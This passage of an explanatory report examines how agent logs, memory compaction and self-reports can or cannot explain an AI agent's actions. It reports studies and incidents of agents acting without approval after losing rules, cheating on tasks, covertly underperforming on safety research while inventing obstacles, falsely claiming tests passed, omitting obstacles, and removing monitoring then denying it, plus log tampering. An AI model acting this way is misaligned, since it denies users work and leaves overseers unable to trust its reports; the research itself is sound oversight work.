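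The OpenTelemetry GenAI conventions are still changing. According to the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.38 added tool definitions and details of tool calls, version 1.40 added a span for retrieval, and version 1.41 added reasoning tokens and whole workflows. In June 2026 the project moved the conventions to a separate repository. Boyu Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) reports that they still had "Development" status there and no official release as of 21 August.

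Shared names would let one explanation tool read traces from many harnesses. The 10,056 sessions described above use OpenTelemetry's format, which shows that the format can hold complete requests. But spans mainly record which operation ran inside which other operation and for how long, so a trace could follow the conventions and still not connect the old refund cases to the conversation they came from.

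### Gaps, costs and tampering

Some model providers return only a summary of the model's reasoning, or none of it, so the harness can't log the full text. A summary omits parts of the reasoning, and a separate process selects which parts. A count of reasoning tokens shows that the model did some reasoning before it requested the payment, but not what that reasoning contained.

Storage grows faster than one might expect, because each model call repeats most of the previous one's input. If every step adds c tokens and the harness saves the full context for each of T calls, it stores

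c + 2c + … + Tc = cT(T + 1)/2

tokens. With 2,000 new tokens per step and 100 calls, that comes to 10.1 million tokens for a history of only 200,000. A harness can avoid most of this by storing each piece of text once and saving each context as an ordered list of references. When it replaces older material with a summary, which developers call compaction, it has to keep both the summary and the original.

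Storing text once also helps with privacy. Otherwise, a customer's name and address would be copied into the record of every later model call, and the shop would have to find each copy if the customer asked it to delete them. Provenance links can also help the shop find stored memories derived from the conversation. Deletion still makes a run harder to explain, because nobody can later reconstruct exactly what the model read. Wang and colleagues list privacy-preserving auditing as an open problem.

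An agent that can edit files may also be able to edit its own log, by accident or otherwise. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* keeps its logging software out of the agent's view, which reduces the risk of tampering but doesn't eliminate it. Another common safeguard is to give each entry a cryptographic hash, a short value computed from the entry's content and the previous entry's hash. Changing an old entry then invalidates every later hash. Anyone who controls the whole log could recompute all the hashes, so the latest one should be stored where the agent can't write. Wang and colleagues found few reports of such protections among the systems they surveyed. These protections don't ensure that an entry was true when it was written, so an agent's own account of its actions could still be wrong.

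### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has the most explicit rules on logging, but they apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, education and access to essential services. The rules could cover an agent that screens job applicants, but probably not a shop's refund agent.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These must include events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring the systems after sale and during use. The article has a detailed minimum list only for certain biometric systems, so it doesn't expressly require a hiring agent to store its full context. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 19* requires providers, who develop the systems, to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The European Commission's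 *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Other law, including data protection law, can override both periods.

None of these logging duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Technical standards are also unfinished. In June, *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that the international standard on AI logging had reached its final draft and that its European counterpart was out for comment.

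The right to an explanation has a different timetable. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, people can ask a deployer to explain an AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right covers decisions that are based on the output of most Annex III systems and have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article is outside the postponed sections, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the Act became generally applicable. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed, and the exemption for existing systems may apply here too. Article 86 may therefore be of little use before December 2027.

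European data protection law already gives people a right to information about automated decisions. *Automated credit assessment* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2025) summarises a ruling about an Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the company responsible must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how, and that handing over an algorithm is not enough. If the company objects that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs both sides' interests.

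The Court also suggested telling people how much different data would have changed the result. A log alone can't show this because it records only the actual result.

### Why a log seldom shows why

Logs can fully explain some steps. Suppose the harness automatically pays any refund under €50 and the parcel cost €30. The rule and the amount explain why the payment went through, because anyone can apply the rule and get the same answer.

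The model's decision to request the refund is harder to explain. The shop's agent could be one that refunds any customer whose parcel is late, or one that does so only after reading old cases in which refunds earned high ratings. In this run, both would read the same text, write the same reasoning and make the same payment request, so the trace can't show which one the shop has. The difference would appear only if the agent handled a late parcel without reading the old cases.

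The shop could look for such runs among its other logs. If refunds were common when the agent had read the old cases and rare when it had not, that would be some evidence that the cases influenced its decisions. But the memory search returns those cases when a new complaint resembles them, and the agent might have refunded customers with such complaints anyway.

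## Working memory and stored memory

A log of the exact context shows what the model could read when it requested the refund, but not how that text got there or what the model had read earlier and could no longer see. To find out, an investigator has to trace information into and out of working memory, and from old conversations into new ones through stored memory.

### What counts as working memory

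Working memory is a term from psychology for the short-term storage and manipulation of information. *Empowering Working Memory for Large Language Model Agents* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) adapted the psychologist Baddeley's model of human working memory to agents, with the LLM as the central component that directs the flow of information. Writers on agents have since defined the term in several ways.

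*HIAGENT* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) limits the term "working memory" to the "essential historical information" that the model needs at a particular point to complete its task. By this definition, an approval rule that the agent can no longer see is still part of its working memory, because the task requires it. The definition also fits poorly with the paper's own formula for an ordinary agent, which includes every past action and observation, whether or not they are essential.

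Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half*, equate working memory in most agents with the active context, which covers the prompt, intermediate reasoning, tool results and cached internal states that the model can access as it runs. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, use the term for the mechanisms that manage the context rather than for its contents.

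An explanation needs a definition based on the information the model has available, rather than the information its task requires. Someone can then check separately whether the available information was enough.

When a model processes text, each layer computes vectors called keys and values for every token, and the software caches them to avoid repeating the work. The text and the model normally determine these vectors, apart from small rounding differences, so a record of the tokens is enough to reconstruct them. But Huang and colleagues describe methods that save space by discarding the cached vectors of tokens that received little attention. A log of the text would then include tokens the model could no longer consult, so it would also need to record which vectors the software had discarded. Some experimental systems store memories only as vectors, which *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*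 calls a black box because people can't easily debug, edit or verify them.

### Operations that change working memory

The simplest agent keeps everything. At step t its working memory is

m_t = (o_t, a_{t−1}, o_{t−1}, …, a_0, o_0),

which is the history H_t with the newest item first. At step 7 of the refund case it would contain all five earlier items. Nothing goes missing, but the text grows with every step until it no longer fits in the context window.

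Most agents that run for a long time therefore work from an edited history. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, express this by putting a function F between the history and the policy:

a_t ~ π(· | F(o_0, a_0, …, o_t)).

F stands for everything that the harness and the model do to the history before the next decision. The table lists the main operations.

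| Operation | What goes into the context | What the model loses | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appending | Each new action and result | Nothing, until the window fills | The order and source of each item |
| Truncating | Only the newest items, or the start of a long result | Everything past the cut, however important | The text removed and the rule for removing it |
| Clearing tool results | A placeholder instead of each old result | The evidence behind earlier decisions | The original results and when they disappeared |
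| Compaction | A summary instead of older text | Whatever the summary omits or distorts | The original, the summary, and the model and prompt that produced it |
| Folding | The outcome of a finished subtask | The steps that led to it | The full subtask and the message that replaced it |
| Editing notes | The current version of a notes file | Deleted entries and earlier wording | Every version and the call that changed it |

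Clearing tool results matters for explanation because a model's misreading of a result can stay in the context after the result is gone. *The Complexity Trap* (2025) describes a version that hides old observations but keeps all of the agent's reasoning and actions. If the harness cleared the carrier's report from the refund case this way, the model would still see its own remark that the parcel was late, but not that the parcel was due in two days.

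Compaction usually happens many times in a long run. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) describes the context just before the k-th compaction as four parts: a fixed prompt P, the previous summary M_{k−1}, the text X_k that has accumulated since, and the latest exchange R_k, which the harness keeps word for word. In the simplest case the compactor C then writes

M_k = C(M_{k−1}, X_k).

A fact missing from both M_{k−1} and X_k cannot reliably be recovered in M_k, so an investigator needs the whole series of summaries to find where it disappeared. Anything in P is safe because the harness resends it each time.

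### A refund after a lost rule

Suppose a shop's agent has a context window of 8,000 tokens and works through a queue of complaints. The counts below exclude its short standing instructions. Early in the session, a supervisor writes that any refund above €200 needs approval. When the conversation reaches 7,500 tokens, the harness summarises the oldest 6,000 into 500. The summary lists the finished cases and the next ones in the queue, but omits the supervisor's rule. The context is now 2,000 tokens long, made up of the 500-token summary and the latest 1,500 tokens of conversation.

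The agent continues for another 3,500 tokens, then refunds a customer €450 without asking anyone. By then the full history is 11,000 tokens long and the context is 5,500.

Someone who reads only those 5,500 tokens will find a reasonable complaint and a reasonable refund. The same context could have come from at least three histories:

- The supervisor gave the rule, and compaction removed it.
- The supervisor never gave a rule.
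- The supervisor gave the rule and later withdrew it, and the summary omitted both messages.

The model's input is the same in all three cases, so the probability of the refund is also the same. But only one history points to a fault in compaction. If there was never a rule, the shop may need to write one, and if the supervisor withdrew the rule, the agent did nothing wrong. The final context can help explain why the model issued the refund, but not why that context didn't mention approval.

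The final context also lacks many other things, such as the weather and the supervisor's name. But an investigator who asks why the agent paid instead of seeking approval knows to look for a rule about approval in the original history.

Finding the rule there does not show that its loss caused the refund. The rule must have still applied and been missing from the context when the model decided, and the model must have been likely to act differently with it. The full history and the exact context can establish the first two conditions. Establishing the third requires an experiment, such as restoring the rule and rerunning the step.

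### How much compaction loses

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an email agent built on the open model gpt-oss-120b. The user asked it to suggest emails to delete, but told it not to act until instructed. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but in 30 of them it deleted emails without approval afterwards. When the user repeated the instruction right after compaction, the number fell to 13.

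The instruction survived compaction in 25 sessions and disappeared in 75. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions that lost the instruction (37%) and in 2 of the 25 that kept it (8%). This is good evidence that the loss mattered, although the sessions came from only 20 random seeds, each continued with five different messages. The loss doesn't fully explain the deletions, because most sessions that lost the instruction had none and two that kept it had some.

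The wider test in *Lost in Context Compaction* inserted constraints into long conversations and found that compactors kept only 17% on average. Constraints survived more often when the conversation was shorter, when they came near its end and when the user labelled them as important. Rules about how to carry out a task survived least often.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested more capable models on longer tasks. In one benchmark, agents had to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule and the tenth omitted about two, even though the summary prompt included an instruction to preserve constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. Part of the increase from the first summary to the tenth may reflect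 which models compacted most often.

They also examined 44 real coding sessions containing 269 user constraints. The next summary kept 81% of these, much better than the 17% above. The studies used different models, and constraints in real sessions probably fit the surrounding work better than those inserted into unrelated text. However, summaries lost similar kinds of constraints in both studies. They lost 6% of requirements about what to build, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of instructions about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover the goal from its files, but a prohibition may exist only in the conversation.

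Salle and colleagues found that agents began cheating on the programming task before the first compaction, so losing the rules can't explain why the cheating started. The researchers suggest that the cheating may even have caused the loss, since a model that is already breaking a rule has little incentive to repeat it in a summary.

If the full history is saved to a file before compaction and the summary includes the file's location, the agent can still retrieve details the summary omits. In tests, this did not improve task scores over ordinary summaries, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored lower with it on one benchmark. An explanation of the agent's behavior should distinguish a rule in its context from a rule in a file it never opened, so the record should show whether the agent opened the file.

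A more direct remedy keeps constraints separate from the summary. *Lost in Context Compaction* used a small model to list the constraints in the user's messages and add that list to each compacted context. The list contained more than 90% of the inserted constraints, and models followed them in 93% to 96% of tests. The list also shows an investigator which rules the model had in its context.

### Folding finished subtasks

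Compaction usually starts when the context is nearly full, which may be in the middle of a piece of work. Folding waits until a subtask is finished. In HiAgent, the system from Hu and colleagues, the model writes a subgoal g_i and then takes actions to reach it. When the model judges the subgoal complete, it writes a summary s_i and the harness hides the detailed steps. If two subgoals are complete and a third is under way, working memory has the form

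m_t = (g_1, s_1, g_2, s_2, g_3, D_3),

where D_3 is the full list of actions and observations for the third subgoal.

The model can retrieve the details of an old subgoal if it needs them, so text that has left the context can return to it.

The experiments used GPT-4 on five kinds of task, such as stacking blocks and changing a tyre, with a limit of 30 steps. HiAgent succeeded in 42% of runs, against 21% for an agent that kept everything in its context, and used 35% less context. Success at changing a tyre rose from 10% to 60%, but success at moving objects between rooms stayed at 50%. Removing the summaries lowered success by 30 points, while removing both the summaries and the ability to retrieve old details lowered it by only 20, which suggests the tests were noisy. These results are now mainly of historical interest, but they showed that a shorter, organised context could improve an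 agent's work.

HiAgent relied on prompts, whereas Sun and colleagues trained a model with 36 billion parameters to manage its own context. The model can open a branch for a subtask and close it with a message that replaces the branch's contents. Training rewarded success and penalised filling the main context, straying from the subtask and making failed tool calls. With at most 32,000 tokens in view, the trained agent answered 62% of questions on a web research benchmark, compared with 54% for the same model trained to keep everything in a window ten times larger. On a coding benchmark the two were nearly equal, at 58.0% and 57.4%.

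Other systems train related skills. According to *ReFold* (2026), SWE-MeM learns when, what and how to compact, and CompactionRL jointly learns to summarise and to carry out the task.

This training makes the agent more capable, but it also adds a new action to explain, which is writing the message that closes a branch. An investigator may need to know why the model kept one finding in that message and left out another. The rewards Sun and colleagues used don't directly encourage the model to write messages from which a person could reconstruct the work.

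*LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (2026) trains agents that can archive and recover parts of their context, and pairs every token the model writes with the context visible at the time. An explanation should use the same pairing, because otherwise it might attribute an early action to text that the agent recovered only later.

### Private notes and the game of Hangman

Working memory can also contain text that the user never sees. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks that depend on this hidden text. In Hangman, the host chooses a secret word and the player guesses letters. Chat systems often discard the model's private reasoning after each turn, so a model that chose a word while reasoning may have no record of it by the next guess.

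Their theorem shows why this is a problem. Suppose the board reads _ABLE and the player guesses C. A host whose word is CABLE must reveal the letter, while one whose word is TABLE must say the guess is wrong. A host that can read only the public conversation receives the same text in both cases, so the probability of each reply is the same whichever word it has, and it can't always be right for both. The theorem assumes that the host could have chosen either word, so it doesn't apply to a host that always chooses TABLE.

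To test this, the researchers let a game run for four turns and copied the conversation several times. In one copy, they asked the agent for its word. In the others, they asked whether the word was a particular candidate, using five candidates that fitted the game so far. The agent passed if it confirmed only the word it had revealed. A second task used the same method with an agent that played a patient with a hidden illness. Each combination of agent, model and task had 50 runs. The table gives the range of pass rates across four open models.

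| What the agent could use | Hangman | Hidden illness |
|---|---|---|
| Public conversation only | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| One of four retrieval-based memory systems | 0–14% | 0–50% |
| All of its earlier private reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| Private notes, updated when the model chose | 6–92% | 10–68% |
| Private notes, updated by a fixed routine | 30–100% | 16–96% |

Private notes clearly helped in Hangman, especially when a fixed routine updated them. They were less reliable in the medical task, where one model often revealed the illness. Baldelli and colleagues conclude that retrieval-based memory did no better than having no memory, but one model scored 50% in the medical task with such a system and 26% without it.

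The agents could edit their notes by rewriting the whole text, adding and deleting lines, or patching exact passages. Rewriting was often the most successful, but it can silently drop any earlier entry. Deletion used approximate matching and could remove the wrong line, and a patch could fail if its target did not match. A record of only the final notes would not show these errors.

The study also shows a limit of questioning an agent afterwards. Some agents named a word when asked but confirmed other words in parallel copies of the same conversation, so their answers did not report a choice they had kept in memory.

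### Present, used and correct

An explanation that cites a piece of information has to address separately whether the information was in the context, whether the model used it, and whether it was true and still applicable. The exact context shows only whether the information was present.

*Delivered, Not Used* (2026) examines how far a record can show that an agent used a memory entry. In one example, the entry and the agent's later action stay the same while the earlier part of the record changes. If the entry contains something new and the action reflects it, the method counts the entry as "acted on". If the agent had already raised the same idea as a possibility, the result is "undetermined", because the record can't show whether the action came from the entry or from the agent's earlier idea. Even "acted on" doesn't prove that the entry caused the action, since a capable agent might have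 reached the same idea alone, so measuring influence requires other methods.

Agents often appear to fail at using memories they have retrieved. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) found that in three memory systems, 61% to 62% of errors occurred after the system had retrieved the relevant memory. But this benchmark tests whether memories lead agents to agree with users inappropriately, so it probably produces unusually many of these errors. In *Mem2ActBench* (2026), where agents had to fill in tool arguments from memory, the most common error was failing to retrieve the evidence, even for strong systems. Failure to use retrieved evidence became more common as the systems improved.

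Showing that a statement is correct requires evidence from outside the context. *TRACE* (2026) gives the example of an authentic booking confirmation, which can still be traced to its source after someone cancels the booking. The system therefore keeps one link to where a statement came from and another to any later event that made it invalid. If the shop's supervisor had raised the approval limit from €200 to €500, an agent could read the old rule, follow it exactly and still ask for approval it didn't need.

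### From an old conversation to a new action

Stored memory raises the same questions over a longer period. In their survey of agent traces, Wang and colleagues treat each memory as evidence with an origin, a history of changes, conditions under which it holds, and later effects. The table follows one memory that could have influenced the original refund case.

| Stage | What happens | How it can go wrong |
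|---|---|---|
| Source event | A customer asks for a refund, receives it and leaves a high rating | The case was unusual |
| Writing | The system stores "late parcel, refund, high rating" | The entry omits that the customer asked for the money |
| Updating | The system merges the entry with similar ones | Exceptions disappear, or the entry outlasts a policy |
| Retrieval | A search returns the entry for a new complaint | A more useful entry falls below the cut-off |
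| Context | The harness gives the entry to the model | Truncation or compaction removes it before the decision |
| Action | The model issues a refund | The model ignores or misapplies the entry |

Retrieval is the easiest stage to explain numerically. Many systems convert the query and every stored entry into vectors and return the k entries whose vectors are closest to the query's. A common measure of closeness between a query vector q and an entry vector v is cosine similarity, (q · v) / (‖q‖ ‖v‖), which is higher when the vectors point in similar directions.

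Suppose two old refund cases score 0.84 and 0.81, and a case where the agent passed on the carrier's news scores 0.80. If k = 2, the model receives only the refund cases. A log of the returned entries would show two sensible matches. Only the scores of the rejected entries would show that a slightly different query, or k = 3, could have given the model an example of the right response.

A vague entry in the context can also have more than one cause. *MemFail* (2026) describes a system that learned that Amara writes to her childhood teacher only when she is in her hometown. When asked whether she would write during a holiday elsewhere, the system retrieved a note that she writes "only during certain visits to places", and the model answered "maybe" instead of "no". The hometown condition could be recovered from the store, but the search did not return it. Someone who read only the context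 might have blamed the writing stage for making the condition vague.

Researchers can separate these stages by replacing each with an ideal version. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) measures accuracy in normal use (A_normal), with the correct stored entries supplied directly (A_stored), and with the original evidence supplied instead (A_raw). The total loss then splits into three parts:

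1 − A_normal = (A_stored − A_normal) + (A_raw − A_stored) + (1 − A_raw).

An agent that uses stored memory can lose accuracy when it writes the memory, when it retrieves it, or when the model reads the retrieved evidence. When the system stored passages of the original text, supplying the right passages raised accuracy from 0.53–0.56 to 0.88–0.95, so most of the loss came from retrieval. When a model wrote notes to store, retrieval accounted for only 6% of the loss, and most of the rest came from writing the notes. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) uses a similar method.

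These figures describe a system's average performance, so they can suggest where to look but can't identify the stage that failed in a particular run. The labels also vary between studies. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) counts an entry without enough detail as a retrieval failure, whereas the other two studies would count it as a writing failure. A developer who read "retrieval failure" in such a report might try to improve the search when the missing detail was never stored.

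## The reasons an agent gives for its actions

Tracing the old refund cases into the context window doesn't show whether they led to the refund. The easiest way to investigate is to read the agent's reasons or ask for them. In its reasoning at step 6, the agent mentioned the delay and the customer's unhappiness, but not the old cases. Either the cases made no difference, or they did and the agent left them out.

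### Reasoning, plans and later explanations

An agent may write a plan at the start of a task, its reasoning just before an action, and an explanation afterwards if someone asks for one. These texts can look alike, but the model has different information when it writes each.

The practice of writing reasoning between actions comes largely from ReAct, a method Yao and colleagues presented in 2023. The model writes a thought, takes an action such as a search, reads the result, and then writes its next thought. In effect, ReAct adds free text to the actions an agent can take. A thought doesn't change the environment, but it stays in the context and so can affect every later action. The main aim was to make agents better at their tasks, and a readable record of reasons was a useful by-product.

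Earlier sections counted written reasoning as part of the action a_t. Here it helps to split the action into the reasoning r_t and the tool call c_t that follows it:

r_t ~ π(· | H_t),  c_t ~ π(· | H_t, r_t).

The history H_t can affect the call directly as well as through the reasoning r_t. So r_t can be a cause of the call and still omit something in H_t that influenced both r_t and the call.

An explanation e that the model writes later, in reply to a question q, has a different form:

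e ~ π(· | τ, q),

where τ is whatever remains of the trajectory in the context. By then τ includes the payment itself and anything that happened afterwards, such as a complaint from the shop's accountant. The table shows what each text might look like in the refund case. The plan and the later explanation are invented.

| Self-report | What the model can draw on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plan at the start | The request and the standing instructions | "Find the parcel and tell the customer when it will arrive" |
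| Reasoning before the action | Everything in the context at that step | "The parcel is late, the customer is unhappy, and a refund would put things right" |
| Explanation on request | What is left of the run, its outcome, and the wording of the question | "I issued a refund because the delay had broken our delivery promise" |

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a post-hoc explanation as one in which the model has to justify an answer it has already given, without changing it. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) argues that a model asked to explain itself produces statistically probable text and has no access to the causes it claims to describe.

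When an agent explains a payment request it made earlier, the model can still draw on the keys and values computed for that request, as long as the earlier context is intact. Those vectors may hold some trace of what produced the request, but nothing ensures that the model uses them to report causes. It could write the same explanation by reading the transcript and inferring a likely motive, as an outsider would.

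Once the harness compacts the context or a different model answers the question, only the text is left, and some of it may be missing. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that, starting with GPT-6.2, OpenAI's API drops earlier reasoning when it detects that a developer's software has edited the history, moved to a lower model version or changed the user's account. If the shop trimmed the conversation and then asked about the refund, the model might have to answer without seeing step 6.

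### Planting a cause

The most direct way to test stated reasoning is to add something that changes the model's behaviour and check whether the reasoning mentions it. Yufeng Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, credits a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues with showing that irrelevant features of a prompt could influence a model's answers without appearing in its explanations. That study is now mainly of historical interest because it tested single answers from older models, but the method also works for agents.

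For the refund agent, a developer could run the same case many times with the old refund records in the context and many times without them. Suppose the agent gives a refund in 80% of runs with the records and 20% of runs without them, and its reasoning never mentions the records. The reasoning then omits a cause in some runs, but not necessarily in all of them. If the records never prevent a refund, a quarter (20/80) of the refunds made with the records present would have happened anyway. The test can therefore show that the reasoning is often incomplete, but not in which runs.

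OpenAI has run a similar comparison on a recent coding agent, GPT-6 Astra, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its account in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (2026). Researchers gave the agent matched coding tasks, presented as either AI safety research or AI capabilities research. It completed about 10% of the hidden grading items under the safety description and about 16% under the capabilities description. Adding an instruction to be careful widened the gap by half.

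The researchers built this test after seeing the agent add unnecessary prerequisites, abandon working solutions and report obstacles that did not exist or it had caused itself. In most of those sessions, its reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform. Marcus Williams, one of the researchers, says they have no evidence that the behaviour was strategic. He suggests that the model may treat such tasks as questionable but avoid refusing them openly.

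This is good evidence that a task's description can change an agent's work without a clear explanation in its reasoning. However, the 10% and 16% measure performance, not the share of runs in which the reasoning left out the description's influence.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) tested models on question answering rather than on agent tasks. The researchers could predict a model's final answer from its internal activity before it wrote any reasoning. They then altered that activity to push the model towards a different answer. When they pushed it towards a wrong one, the model sometimes invented facts to support the answer, and sometimes gave true facts that didn't support it. Reasoning can therefore come after a model has settled on an answer and serve to justify it. But a model that can settle on an answer before it reasons may not have needed the reasoning, so the result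 may not carry over to tasks that take many steps.

### Changing the reasoning

Another test changes the reasoning but leaves the facts alone. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short, paraphrased it or inserted mistakes. If the answer stays the same through all these changes, the reasoning probably contributed little to it.

*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) applied the idea to agents that manage log files. The researchers built pairs of situations that differed only in whether a file was locked, and tested two small open models on them, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Without written reasoning, the lock had a modest effect. Across 114 pairs, Qwen3-8B moved the file 4 times when it was locked and 18 times when it was unlocked. For Qwen3.5-9B, the figures were 9 and 31 across 104 pairs. Written reasoning made the models respond more strongly to the lock. When the researchers swapped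 the reasoning between the two situations in a pair, the action appeared to follow the reasoning the model had received.

In a harder version, the lock changed once before the decision, so the model had to work out the current state. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B did badly, moving the file in 17 pairs when it was locked and in only 4 when it was unlocked. With its own reasoning, it moved the file in 4 and 37 pairs, respectively. The written reasoning seems to have been necessary here, since without it the model tended to act on the outdated state. But the models are small, and the original pairs came from only 68 and 29 episodes, so they are not fully independent.

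This kind of test shows whether an action depends on the reasoning, but not whether the reasoning is complete. Deleting step 6 might well prevent the refund even if the model wrote step 6 because of the old cases. An unchanged action is also hard to interpret. If a developer deleted only the words "the parcel is late" and the agent still paid, the model might have taken the same fact from the carrier's report.

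### Comparing words with actions

The third approach compares what an agent wrote with what it did, so it needs no intervention. Wang used simulated poker, where software can calculate a reasonable reference action for every hand. Wang separated two possible failures: an agent could act against its stated decision, or that decision could conflict with the agent's reasoning.

Agents rarely acted against a stated decision. When they had to write the decision on a separate line, the mismatch rate was 0.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner, although DeepSeek wrote the line in only 62% of its responses. When software instead inferred the decision from phrases in the reasoning, the apparent mismatch rate rose to 26% for Haiku and 22% for Flash-Lite, because the reasoning often mentioned several moves before settling on one and the software picked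 the wrong one. A developer who sees a large gap between an agent's words and actions should therefore check how the software identified the agent's decision.

Decisions conflicted with the reasoning much more often. In one hand, Haiku estimated a 0.42 chance of winning and calculated that staying in required only 0.167. It restated the rule it had to follow, which was to raise if the first number exceeded the second by more than 0.05. The difference was 0.253, so the rule required a raise, but Haiku only called, citing the hand's "marginal strength".

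Haiku departed from the reference action in 731 of 1,928 fully labelled decisions. In 218 of the 653 errors that Wang could diagnose, about a third, Haiku had plausible numbers and the correct rule but reached a decision that didn't follow from them. All but one of these decisions were more cautious than the rule required. When Wang told the model to apply the rule mechanically, such decisions fell from 13.9% to 6.8% of the total. They made up only 8% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's diagnosable errors, so the problem varies by model.

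"Haiku followed its rule" would therefore have been a wrong explanation in those hands. The remark about marginal strength was a better clue because it at least suggested caution, but a further test would be needed to show that it gave the real reason.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared plans, tool logs and final reports in a collection of 5,851 coding sessions by real developers. A final report resembles a later explanation, because the agent writes it after the work, although usually without a specific question to answer. The researchers reduced plans, logs and reports to sequences of broad action types, such as reading, writing and running commands. For a plan P and a log L, they measured departure from the plan as

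Div(P, L) = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|,

where LCS is the length of the longest sequence of actions that appears in both, in the same order but not necessarily without gaps. If the plan is read, write, run and the log is read, run, write, then LCS is 2 and the divergence is 1/3.

On average, agents abandoned 27.7% of their planned steps. Developers were no more likely to later change the code an agent wrote when the agent had strayed further from its plan, so by this measure the departures don't seem to have been mistakes. Agents learn as they work, and a plan written before they have read the code often needs to change.

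Final reports referred to only 9.4% of the actions in the log. The typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims. A summary should be shorter than the log, so these omissions are less serious than false claims. In one report, the agent claimed that all tests had passed, although it had searched the test files and never run them. In another, the agent claimed to have created a pull request, a proposal to merge code, when it had only looked up existing information.

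A person checked 99 such claims against the logs and found support for 36. The 99 came from claims that simple matching rules could not settle, so the share without support is not an error rate for reports in general. A language model doing the same check accepted 66, which is a reason to be cautious about automated checking.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that reports moved closer to the original plan as the work departed from it. They scored each report R by how much better it matched the plan than the log:

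Rep = [LCS(R, P) − LCS(R, L)] / |R|.

The correlation between this score and divergence was 0.55. Part of this correlation is built into the formulas. Rep can be positive only when the agent departs from its plan, because if the agent carries out the whole plan in order, any sequence shared by the report and the plan also appears in the log. Some correlation would probably appear even if agents ignored their plans when writing their reports, so the evidence that reports drift back towards plans is weaker than it looks.

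An agent can also report its actions accurately without having an adequate basis for them. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) checks actions against the evidence the agent had established beforehand, without reading its reasoning. Software replays the recorded run and checks whether the agent made the required enquiries and used the right tool, target and arguments. In controlled tests, agents sometimes retrieved relevant information but acted without the decisive evidence. The refund could pass a check on the tool and amount but fail the check on evidence.

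*Verify Before You Commit* (2026) argues for making such checks before the agent acts. Many existing methods compare several reasoning attempts or ask an outside critic, but do not check whether the evidence available at the time supports each step. Unsupported reasoning can then enter memory and mislead later runs.

### Obstacles missing from reports

One common way an agent's report can mislead is by leaving out obstacles that blocked its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models did this more often than GPT-6 Astra in two tests, though they performed about as well on most of the company's alignment tests. The accompanying system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), describes both models as more likely to "omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

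An agent's report can mislead by omission even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose an agent has to compare sales in three regions and can't open the file for one of them. A report that accurately describes the other two without mentioning the missing file leaves the reader to assume that the third region was unremarkable.

OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce these omissions. This suggests that the models often still had the information about the obstacles and could report it when told to. It doesn't show why they had left it out. One guess is that brevity played a part, since Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI's developer guide describes GPT-6.2 Astra as more concise by default than earlier models.

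OpenAI had already shelved an earlier version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some tests the model had not accurately disclosed its actions. Asking an agent directly doesn't always help. SMARTmania's *Agent OpenAI vyhodil z kódu bezpečnostní monitoring* describes an OpenAI agent that considered a change in its reasoning, made it, and then falsely denied making it. A log kept by the harness is a better source than the agent's own account for what the agent did and for any obstacle that left an error message.

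### What each self-report is evidence of

The best argument for relying on stated reasoning is that a model may need to write out its reasoning to do hard tasks. It does a limited amount of computation for each token, so it may have to carry out a long calculation partly in text. The file-lock experiment is a small example. In such cases, someone who reads the reasoning is reading part of the process that produced the action.

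The argument covers only the parts of a decision that the model has to work out in writing. If the shop's agent had to calculate a refund for three items with different discounts, it would probably use its written arithmetic to reach the amount. Deciding whether to give a refund takes no long calculation, so step 6 could be a justification for a choice the model was already likely to make.

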